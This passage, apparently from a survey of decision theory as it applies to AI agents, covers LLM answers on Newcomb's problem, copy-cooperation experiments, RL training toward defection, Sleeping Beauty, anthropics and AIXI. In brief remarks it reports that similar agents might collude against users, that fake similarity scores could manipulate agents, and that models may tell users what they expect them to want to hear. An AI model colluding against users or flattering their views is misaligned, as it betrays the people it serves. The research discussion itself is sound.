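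Nobody has established why. Better reasoning may lead models away from CDT, but their training data also contains many arguments against it. Much of the debate about FDT and UDT took place on the forum LessWrong, where one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about nine to one in a 2013 survey. Among professional philosophers surveyed in 2020, two-boxing was the most popular answer, with about 39%. Companies that train their models on Claude's output might also pass on its views. The correlation doesn't show which of these explanations are right, because newer models tend both to be more capable and to have different training data. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts attitudes as well as capability does.

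### Asking models directly

An informal survey in early 2026 covered four models from American companies (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem and answered one-third to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what an agent should believe when it can't tell how often it has woken up. On the smoking lesion, six said they would smoke, though Kimi had little confidence in its answer, and Qwen declined to give a personal view. FDT recommends both taking one box and smoking.

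The models' preference for one box looks less like the result of a decision theory when the prize is smaller. The surveyor asked whether they would still take one box if the opaque box could hold $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 ≈ $1,010. Taking one box is better only if the predictor's accuracy is above 99.95%. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both, but Grok still took one after calculating roughly the same amounts as DeepSeek.

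The surveyor thought that the models that switched had not been reasoning from principle. But EDT and FDT both recommend the option with the higher expected value, which at 99% accuracy is now two boxes, and CDT recommends two boxes as well. Grok's answer therefore fits none of the three theories. Grok may just have learned that one-boxing is the answer to Newcomb's problem.

The survey was small, and its author called it an exploration. The author also ran two of the models while logged in to an account that might have stored personal preferences, although anonymous runs gave much the same results. Wording can matter a good deal. In another informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes by default, but took one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. FDT recommends taking one box, so a model that names FDT as the correct theory does not necessarily follow it.

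Answers to practical questions can be ambiguous too. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on an Anthropic model, describes a case in which a programmer asks an assistant to check her machine-learning code. The assistant notices that the code will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT prescribes. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times it was asked whether the assistant must warn her. That is the "CDT" answer, but a model could give it simply because of its views about what an assistant owes a user.

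### Playing against a similar model

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving a model a game to play. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the twin version, but with one point added to each payoff. They told each model to maximise its own points. They also told it that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to its own and that the other player knew this. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and sampled each decision ten times.

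Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at the highest levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

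The models' written reasoning suggests that the six cooperated out of self-interest. The reasoning rarely mentioned the players' joint welfare, but as similarity rose it more often included the argument that similar players would make the same choice. Models that calculated an expected value usually treated X as the chance that the other player would match them, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 2 points with probability X and nothing otherwise, while defecting always earns 1, so cooperating is better when X is above 50%. A few models assumed that a player who didn't match them would do the opposite, which gives the same 75% threshold as for the imperfect twin.

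Changing the payoffs tests this explanation. When each player got three extra points if the other cooperated, mutual cooperation was worth 5 and mutual defection was still worth 1. Under the first calculation, cooperating is then better above 20% similarity instead of 50%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma started cooperating at much lower similarity, but GPT still defected throughout.

The models were much less careful about where the similarity score came from. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them it was based on a particular test, such as one on moral dilemmas, personality or scientific knowledge, but this made little difference. When the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told that a score existed but was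 unavailable. An EDT agent should respond to similarity only if it is evidence of what the other player will do, which matching coin tosses are not.

The researchers then measured how often five of the models actually gave the same answers to test questions, and had them play the game with these agreement rates as similarity scores. With scores based on moral dilemmas, the average payoff was 1.73, where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. With scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models often disagreed, it was 1.02. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations for the same exam, they gave much higher scores and the average payoff rose to 1.62. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use made-up scores to manipulate deployed agents, and that similar agents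 might collude against users.

### Training a model on games with its copies

The August 2026 research note examined whether training a model to defect against its copies would also change what it says about decision theory in general. The experiment used reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.6, one of the six models that cooperated at high similarity. In reinforcement learning, a model's answers are scored, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answer that scored well.

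The training set had 32 prompts, each describing a one-off game with another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In one, two market stalls each had to hold their price or cut it. Others hid the game in an innocent task, such as writing a haiku that the grader checked only for a mention of a river. None included words such as "prisoner", "cooperate", "defect" or "twin", but Kimi still reliably recognised the type of game. At each step Kimi produced 16 answers to each prompt, making 512 per step, and training stopped after 70 steps, when Kimi's behaviour had settled.

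In a sample from the first step, Kimi reasoned at length that the other stallholder would make the same choice as Kimi, and held its price. In a sample from the last step, it reasoned that cutting the price was better whatever the other stallholder did, and cut it.

Kimi's stated views changed too. When asked which decision theory is correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before, in tests with 1,000 samples. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT only to CDT only, 2 moved the other way, and 1 moved from neither to CDT only. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that had agreed with EDT alone. Only 3 of the 24 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 8 involved several parties, so the change spread well beyond the kind of game used in training.

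Kimi did not appear to get much worse at the subject. It still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, and any decline was hard to distinguish from chance.

### Why the training favours defection

Each answer's score was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15 answers in its group. The training then reinforced answers according to how far their scores were above or below the group's average.

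Suppose that a share *p* of a large group cooperates. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the scores are:

Cooperator: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

Defector: *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 2*p*

Group average: *p*(2*p* − 1) + (1 − *p*)2*p* = *p*

A cooperator therefore scores 1 − *p* below the average and a defector scores *p* above it. Defecting earns one point more whatever *p* is, so the training makes defection more likely. But the average score is *p*, which is highest when everyone cooperates.

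In a group of 16 the numbers are slightly different, because an answer doesn't play against itself. If 8 answers cooperate, each cooperator faces 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and scores (7 − 8)/15 = −0.07. Each defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and scores 16/15 = 1.07. The group average is 0.5, so training pushes every cooperating answer down by 0.57 and every defecting one up by the same amount.

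| Cooperators in the group of 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If all 16 cooperate, every answer scores the average and nothing changes. But if one defects, training strongly reinforces that answer, and the group starts to move down the table.

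Half of the prompts offered 10 points instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator. Defectors still outscore cooperators within the group, by an even larger margin. But universal cooperation is no longer best for the group, because a cooperator and a defector earn 9 points in total, while two cooperators earn only 2. The group's average score is highest when about 56% cooperate.

Kimi's average score fell during training, and one critic in the discussion of the note took this as a sign of a broken method. Others replied that this is how standard reinforcement learning works, since it improves a model's choices while treating the other copies' choices as fixed, as a CDT agent does. The trained Kimi would earn more than the original against any fixed opponent, but less against itself. Defectors also have higher raw scores, so subtracting the group average isn't the cause. Bell and colleagues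 had already proved a related result in 2021 for a class of learning agents. When rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its actions, sufficient exploration can lead these agents to settle only on policies characteristic of CDT.

The defection alone does not show that Kimi had adopted CDT, because EDT can also recommend defecting here. The copies have the same probability of cooperating, but Kimi may not know what it is. If Kimi is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1, its own choice reveals what the other copy will do, and EDT recommends cooperating. If Kimi has measured the probability exactly, its choice gives it no further evidence about the other copy, and EDT recommends defecting, much as in the tickle defence. If Kimi starts out thinking that every probability is equally likely, cooperating raises its estimate to 2/3 and defecting lowers it to 1/3. With the original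 payoffs, the expected payoff is 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 for cooperating and 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 for defecting, so EDT again recommends defecting.

The change in Kimi's stated views is therefore more surprising. One commenter, who generally prefers FDT, thought FDT should probably also recommend defecting in this set-up. He suggested that Kimi moved towards CDT because CDT offers the most straightforward argument for defecting, and because people associate CDT with defecting.

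### Stated views and real training

Kimi's new view also depended on how the question was worded. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its reasoning suggests that the mention of the forum led it back to the forum's arguments. This gives some support to another commenter, who doubts that a model has one true preference among decision theories and thinks it tells users what it expects them to want to hear, since someone who asks about FDT probably likes it.

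The research note gives several reasons why its result may not apply widely. Its set-up was very simple and designed to produce the effect with little effort. Companies are unlikely to train models on games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma, and the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more ordinary multi-agent training. Further training might also easily remove the effect. However, models can learn to defect in less artificial set-ups. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard multi-agent reinforcement learning made initially cooperative models opportunistic. It also found that an algorithm that accounts for how the other agents learn could train models to cooperate without being easy to exploit.

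Another remedy suggested in the note is to have the model choose the policy it would want all its copies to follow. With the original payoffs, that policy is to cooperate every time, so there are no defections to reinforce. But if defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points, the best shared policy would be to cooperate 75% of the time. A model that can't randomise reliably would again drift towards defection, unless it had a tool that supplied random numbers.

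Companies could also reward the whole team instead of each copy. Training on that reward would give the model the concern for the total payoff that Schwarz would build into an agent. Several people in the discussion of the note expect companies to train their agents roughly this way, because they need copies of a model to work together. One of DTBench's developers thinks companies have not yet done much training that would favour CDT, since stronger models have so far moved away from it.

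## How an agent should reason about which observer it is

The copies of Kimi that played against each other all read the same prompt, so it didn't matter to any of them which copy it was. It would matter if the copies had different jobs, or if the number of copies depended on something they didn't know. An agent in that position has self-locating uncertainty, like the robot that had a perfect map of two buildings but didn't know which robot it was. An agent that doesn't know what day it is has the same kind of uncertainty.

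Philosophers describe uncertainty about which observer one is using centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a particular person and time marked in them. Learning an ordinary fact rules out whole worlds, while learning one's identity or the date can rule out positions within a world. An agent can use Bayes's rule to respond to ordinary facts, but it needs a theory of anthropics to decide how much weight to give each position. The choice of theory matters most when some worlds contain more positions than others.

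### Sleeping Beauty

Most of the debate is about a case from *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and use a fair coin to decide whether to wake her once or twice. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. If the coin lands tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget waking on Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but every awakening feels the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

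Elga's answer is one-third. Beauty is in one of three situations: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails situations are equally probable. The researchers don't need the result until Monday night, so they can wait until then to toss the coin. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she would therefore be predicting the toss of a fair coin, and her credence in heads (her degree of confidence in it) should be one-half. This makes the two Monday situations equally probable, so all three situations have a probability of one-third. Frequencies also support this answer, because in 100 runs of the experiment, about 50 awakenings follow heads and about 100 follow tails.

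The philosopher David Lewis defended one-half. He argued that Beauty was sure on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking up and should keep the same credence. Elga agrees that she has learned nothing that rules out a possible world, but he concludes that a rational person's credence can change without such news. On Sunday the date had no bearing on the coin, but when she wakes it does, because heads is impossible if today is Tuesday. Elga's view violates a well-known principle that people should already hold the opinions they know they will rationally come to hold, since Beauty's credence on Sunday is one-half even though she knows it will rationally be one-third on Monday.

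Lewis's view also has a problem. He gives "heads and Monday" a probability of one-half, and "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" one-quarter each. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to two-thirds, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed that someone could exploit her. On Sunday she would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands tails. Once she learns that it is Monday, she would sell it back for 34 cents, losing 16 cents however the coin lands.

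Some halfers (people who answer one-half) avoid this by letting only facts about the world affect Beauty's credence in heads. She always knew there would be a Monday, so learning that today is Monday leaves her credence at one-half. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) also rejects both standard answers and proposes what he calls a hybrid model.

The philosopher Michael Titelbaum found a problem for halfers of this kind. Suppose a friend shows Beauty a red paper on one day and a blue paper on the other, using a die to decide the order, and she wakes to a red one. She has now learned a fact about the world, that she sees red at some point. This rules out the case where the coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. Three equally likely cases remain, and the coin landed heads in only one, so these halfers must now answer one-third, even though the colour of the paper has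 nothing to do with the coin. Any real awakening contains some such detail, so it is hard to see when they would ever answer one-half.

### Two rules for weighing one's own existence

The two most popular general rules are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), which Nick Bostrom discussed at length in his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. Scientists need some such rule even in ordinary work. In a large enough universe, some observer gets any given instrument reading by fluke. The fact that someone got a reading is therefore evidence of very little, and scientists have to reason from the fact that they themselves got it.

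On SSA, an agent should reason as if it were a random sample from the observers who actually exist. As *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022) describes the procedure, the agent starts with a view of the world that ignores its own existence, and then updates on finding itself in its particular body, place and time. On SIA, an agent should reason as if it were a random sample from all the observers who might exist, given what it knows. For a possible world *w* and the agent's evidence *e*:

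SSA: P(*w* | *e*) ∝ P(*w*) × *n*(*w*) / *N*(*w*)

SIA: P(*w* | *e*) ∝ P(*w*) × *n*(*w*)

Here P(*w*) is the probability of the world before the agent considers its own existence, *n*(*w*) is the number of observers in that world with exactly the agent's evidence, and *N*(*w*) is the number of observers in its reference class, the group from which the agent assumes it was randomly drawn. The ∝ means that the agent calculates the right-hand side for every world and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

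In the Sleeping Beauty problem, each awakening counts as an observer. SSA gives heads a weight of 1/2 × 1/1 and tails 1/2 × 2/2, so Beauty's credence in heads is one-half. SIA gives heads a weight of 1/2 × 1 and tails 1/2 × 2, so her credence in heads is one-third.

The SSA calculation assumed that the reference class contains only Beauty's awakenings. If it also contains ten other people, such as the researchers, the weights for heads and tails become 1/2 × 1/11 and 1/2 × 2/12, and her credence in heads falls to 35%. As bystanders are added, it approaches one-third. This is awkward for SSA because the bystanders seem irrelevant, and any boundary for the class can look arbitrary. SIA gives the same answer for any reference class that includes every position the agent might be in.

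### Doomsday and the presumptuous philosopher

The best-known application of SSA is the Doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed. *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* introduces it with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. Someone draws a ball at random from one of the urns, without knowing which, and gets number 7. The probability of drawing that ball is 1/10 from the small urn and 1/1,000,000 from the large one, so the probability that the urn is the small one is 99.999%.

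Now replace the balls with people, numbered in order of birth. About 60 billion humans were born before us, according to *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001). Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and someone who has studied the dangers gives the smaller number a probability of 1%. If she is a random sample from all humans, her birth rank is 1,000 times as probable if the total is the smaller number. The weights are 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the smaller number and 0.99 for the larger, so the probability that humanity will end early rises from 1% to 91%.

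The argument depends on including future people in the reference class. If the class contains only people alive today, whose number is the same on both hypotheses, the probability of early doom stays at 1%. Schwarz shows how strange the reasoning is with a case in which fewer people will ever live if an unknown digit is even than if it is odd. We should presumably start with a probability of one-half for each. With the population figures above, our early birth rank would then make us 99.9% sure that the digit is even.

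The argument fails under SIA. A world with 1,000 times as many people gets 1,000 times the weight, which exactly cancels the effect of learning her birth rank. Each world contains one person with her rank, so *n* in the formula is 1 for both worlds and the probability stays at 1%.

But SIA also leads to a strange conclusion, which Bostrom illustrated with the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two universes they consider equally likely, one with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion trillion. They are preparing an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the larger universe a trillion trillion times more likely. Even if they run the experiment and it favours the smaller universe, with a one-in-a-million error rate, he will still give odds of a billion billion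 to one on the larger.

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) points out that this argument works only if the larger universe also contains far more philosophers in exactly this position. If each universe contains only one, *n* is again 1 in both, and SIA gives even odds. However, a universe so much larger might well contain that many duplicates, and some defenders of SIA accept the philosopher's conclusion.

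### A ticket at each awakening

One could try to settle the matter by asking how Beauty should bet. Suppose that at each awakening the researchers offer her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay for it?

On Sunday she can work out the best policy without any view about self-location. If she always buys at price *x*, she loses *x* after heads and gains 2(1 − *x*) after tails, because she buys twice. The average is

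½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*

which is positive when *x* is below two-thirds of a dollar, or about 67 cents.

When she wakes, what she will pay depends on both her credence and her decision theory. A CDT agent considers only the ticket in front of her, because buying it doesn't cause her to buy another. The ticket is worth her credence in tails, which is 67 cents if she is a thirder and 50 cents if she is a halfer. An EDT agent treats buying now as evidence that she buys at every awakening, so she counts the gain after tails twice. If she is a halfer, her sum is the same as on Sunday and she pays up to 67 cents. If she is a thirder, it is

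⅓ × (−*x*) + ⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) = 4/3 − 5*x*/3

and she pays up to 80 cents.

| | Credence in heads 1/2 | Credence in heads 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 50 cents | 67 cents |
| EDT | 67 cents | 80 cents |

The EDT thirder counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once in her estimate of what buying achieves. At 75 cents a ticket, she loses an average of 12.5 cents per run of the experiment. The CDT halfer doesn't count the second awakening at all, so she turns down 60-cent tickets that would earn her an average of 10 cents per run.

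A bookmaker can guarantee that both of them lose money. On Sunday the EDT thirder accepts an even bet of 60 cents on heads. She then pays 80 cents for each ticket. After heads she wins 60 cents and loses 80, and after tails she loses 60 and wins 20 twice, so she is 20 cents down either way. The CDT halfer accepts an even bet of 75 cents on tails on Sunday, then sells tickets for 50 cents each, and ends up 25 cents down either way. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised a set of bets like the second one. He added that the bookmaker must sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty and forget as she does. If the bookmaker knew the day and made his offer only on Monday, Beauty could infer the day from the offer.

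The philosopher R. A. Briggs showed that CDT thirders are safe from such traps, and so are EDT halfers who let only facts about the world affect their credence. Because an agent's bets depend on both its credence and its decision theory, they can't be used to judge either one separately, and the agent's designer has to choose the two together. A designer who found EDT and a credence of one-third convincing for separate reasons would build an agent that overpays.

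The EDT halfer may not be safe from Dutch books after all. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) constructs a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which EDT agents are certain to lose money, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument requires that an agent's choice be evidence of what she would do when her information is different but "symmetric". Titelbaum's coloured papers show why this requirement matters. When the halfer sees red, her credence in heads drops to one-third. If she also thinks that buying on red is a sign that she buys on blue, she will pay up to 80 cents, like the EDT thirder. A CDT thirder would still pay at most 67.

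### Choosing a policy without choosing a credence

Sunday's calculation used only the coin's ordinary probability and the total payoff. Armstrong proposes that agents calculate the same way after waking. He calls this anthropic decision theory (ADT) and describes it as the anthropic version of UDT.

An ADT agent looks for what Armstrong calls a self-confirming linking, a restriction on several agents' joint decisions that comes true if they all believe it. For identical copies, "We will all decide alike" is self-confirming but "We will decide differently" is not, because copies who believed the second would still reason their way to the same choice. The agent accepts such a link with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility, using the probabilities an outsider would give each world.

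How much Beauty will pay for the ticket now depends on what she cares about. If she adds up the gains from all her awakenings, or gives all the money to one cause, she will pay up to 67 cents. If she cares about the average gain per awakening, she will pay up to 50 cents, because the second ticket after tails doesn't change that average. If her average also covers ten bystanders, she will pay up to 65 cents, which matches the 65% probability of tails that SSA gives with those ten people in the reference class. Armstrong suggests that deciding whom to include in the reference class is closely parallel to deciding whose welfare to include in an average.

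Selfish agents are harder to classify. Suppose the researchers create one person if the coin lands heads and two identical people if it lands tails, and each cares only about herself. She might care about whoever is created if the coin lands heads, since that person is just like her, in which case she pays up to 50 cents. Or she might care only about her own body, which might never have existed if the coin had landed heads, in which case she pays up to 67 cents.

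Armstrong treats the presumptuous philosopher the same way. If the philosopher is selfish, he wins only one prize if he is right about the larger universe, so he bets at even odds. If he wants to maximise everyone's total winnings, he accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion copies of him win the same bet. Accepting those odds is no stranger than taking any other gamble with a small chance of an enormous gain.

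The Doomsday argument reappears as a preference between tickets. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if some event saves humanity, and another pays $1 if an unrelated event happens. Each event has a probability of one-half. With the population figures above, someone who cares about average welfare values the second ticket about 500 times as highly as the first. This is because a dollar raises the average more when the population is smaller, not because she is more afraid of extinction than anyone else.

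Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* similarly argues that an agent should think of itself as all its copies at once and use ordinary prior probabilities. One objection is that this leaves the original question unanswered. A physicist may want to know how large the universe is without planning to bet on it, and Beauty may just be curious about the coin. Armstrong acknowledges that he sidesteps the question of what to believe.

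His defence is that the usual arguments for having one particular credence fail here. The frequency of heads is one-third if we count awakenings and one-half if we count experiments, and bets can't determine the right credence without a decision theory. Briggs found that aiming for accuracy doesn't determine it either. Suppose Beauty wants to minimise the squared distance between her credence in heads, *h*, and the truth, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If she adds up her errors over all awakenings, she minimises ½(1 − *h*)² + ½ × 2*h*², and the best *h* is one-third. If she averages them within each experiment, the 2 disappears and the best *h* is one-half.

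This casts doubt on whether Beauty's question has a single answer. The argument is less persuasive for the physicist, who still has to decide how her own observations bear on theories of the universe. Armstrong's method starts from the probabilities an outsider would assign to each world. Beauty can get these from the coin toss, but the physicist has no equivalent source of probabilities for the size of the universe.

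### Programs with copies

Developers can easily do to software what the researchers do to Beauty, though no one can do it to a person. They can restore a program to an earlier state, which has the same effect as the drug, or run a thousand copies of it. If the language models that answered one-third in the informal survey really held that credence and followed EDT, they would pay up to 80 cents for the ticket.

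A program may also be unsure whether it is in a simulation. Suppose it thinks its developer was equally likely to have run it in 99 simulated trials before deploying it once, or to have deployed it once without any trials. It can't tell a trial from deployment. On SSA, with the program's own runs as the reference class, the probability that it is now in a trial is 49.5%. On SIA, it is 98%.

Neither figure determines what an updateless program should do. If the trials have no effect on anything the program cares about, its best policy is whatever works best in deployment, however many trials there are. If the developer will deploy it only when it behaves well in the trials, it must also consider how its policy affects whether it gets deployed.

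Neal showed that in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can have a reason to take one box if it might be the predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) investigates whether suitable self-locating beliefs could more generally lead CDT agents to the policy that looked best in advance. One version of this approach gives the agent credences about its future actions as well as about the state it is in. Where the approach succeeds, a designer could make a CDT agent behave like an updateless one by changing where it thinks it might be, without changing its decision theory.

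## Agents that are part of the world they model

Sleeping Beauty doesn't know what day it is, but she knows exactly how the experiment works. Most agents also have to learn how their world works. The standard ideal of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is completely separate from the world it learns about, so a theory of agents inside their world would have to replace the parts of AIXI that depend on this separation.

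### AIXI

At each step AIXI takes an action *a* and receives a percept, made up of an observation *o* and a reward *r*. It tries to maximize its total reward up to some final step *m*. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing its percepts. A program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments get more. These starting weights are called the Solomonoff prior.

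AIXI drops every program whose output doesn't match its experience so far, and plans using the rest. Its action at step *k* is

*a*ₖ = arg max{*a*ₖ} Σ{*o*ₖ*r*ₖ} … max{*a*ₘ} Σ{*o*ₘ*r*ₘ} [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × Σ{*q*} 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The curly brackets show what each maximum or sum ranges over. The last sum covers the programs that output exactly the percepts *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ when the actions are *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, so it gives the weight of one complete history. AIXI multiplies this weight by the rewards still to come in that history and sums the results over all possible percepts. At each step it picks the action with the highest total, assuming it will choose the same way at every later step.

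Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's experience, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the shorter program is running, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. If the longer one is running, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 5. With one step left, the expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 1 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right one. With more steps left, it would also consider that the first pull reveals which program is running.

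AIXI needs unlimited computing power. It considers only environments that a program can produce, but no program can compute AIXI itself. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, the agent consists of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment.

### The embedded agency programme

Demski and Garrabrant want to understand agents inside their world as well as we understand AIXI. An embedded agent has no clearly defined inputs and outputs. It is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it consists of the same kind of parts as everything around it. They divide the open problems into four areas, which they regard as aspects of a single problem:

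- Decision theory asks how an agent can choose the best action when its choice is just another fact about the environment.
- Research on embedded world-models asks how an agent can represent a world that is much bigger than the agent and contains it.
- Research on robust delegation asks how an agent can create a more intelligent successor, or become one, without losing its original goals.
- Research on subsystem alignment asks how an agent can avoid having parts that work against it or against each other.

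Anthropics belongs to the second area because an agent inside the world has to work out where it is in its own model. The more basic difficulty is that the agent may have no accurate model in which to locate itself.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

An exact model of the world would include an exact model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the agent. An agent could still know the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. Its uncertainty would then be logical, which Bayes's rule doesn't cover.

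A Bayesian agent starts with a list of possible environments and learns by shifting probability among them. If the true environment starts with nonzero probability, the agent's beliefs have a grain of truth. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that such an agent's predictions about the whole future converge to the true probabilities. This holds even if the environment keeps changing, as long as the agent's hypothesis describes the changes.

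A simple case shows what can happen without a grain of truth. Suppose an agent watches repeated tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 tosses, one side will typically be about 80 ahead, and the agent will favour one of its false hypotheses by about a trillion trillion to one. If the tosses continue, the other side will eventually get just as far ahead and the agent will become just as sure of the other hypothesis, and these reversals will continue forever.

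Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent's probabilities may not match actual frequencies, that its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be badly wrong, and that it may misidentify what causes what.

If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, a Bayesian agent's total score never falls behind that of any of its hypotheses by more than a fixed amount, which depends on that hypothesis's starting probability. This holds even if none of the hypotheses is true, so AIXI predicts almost as well as any computable method in any world. But good predictions don't guarantee good decisions. The agent watching the coin predicts about as well as the better of its two hypotheses, yet when it favours 2/3 it will pay up to 67 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads and is worth only 50 cents. The known proofs that AIXI acts well all assume a grain of truth.

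A small agent also has to use simplified models, such as one of tables and chairs instead of atoms. It then needs to know when to switch to a more detailed model and how to translate between the two. Demski and Garrabrant think probability theory gives no good account of how to do this. The translation matters for the agent's goals as well as its beliefs, because the things it values may not appear in the more detailed model.

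### Agents that model each other

An agent that is part of the world is too small to model all of it in detail, and its model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker trying to map the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see her map and build the road somewhere else, so any map she draws will be wrong, however much space she has.

Two agents trying to outguess each other face much the same problem. If each simulates the other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither simulation ever finishes. Game theorists usually avoid this by assuming that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. That assumption doesn't explain how players who start out uncertain about each other would reach an equilibrium.

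The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a partial explanation in 1993 by proving that Bayesian players in a repeated game end up arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if each starts with a grain of truth about the others' policies. This condition is hard to meet because each player's best policy depends on which policies it thinks the others might have, and the others must have included that best policy among their hypotheses.

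*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy cooperates until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and defects from then on. If a player is sure that its opponent follows one of these policies, its own best response is also in the set, whatever probabilities it gives to the possible rounds. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, their best responses may no longer be in the set. Adding those responses changes what each player believes, which changes the best responses again.

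AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable. Two AIXIs are therefore not guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. One kind can determine whether any ordinary program will stop. It can't do this for programs that use the oracle itself, so those programs need a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle avoids this hierarchy by answering questions about programs that use the same oracle.

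Each question names a program, an input and a fraction *p*. It asks whether the program would output 1 on that input with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle follows three rules:

1. If the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
2. If the program outputs 0 with a probability greater than 1 − *p*, the oracle answers no.
3. Otherwise the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

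The third rule applies when the probability is exactly *p*, and can also apply when the program might run forever. It prevents paradoxes. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 more than half the time, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is wrong in both cases. The oracle therefore has to answer yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the oracle may randomise.

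The same thing happens in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins 1 if they differ.

| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Matcher shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

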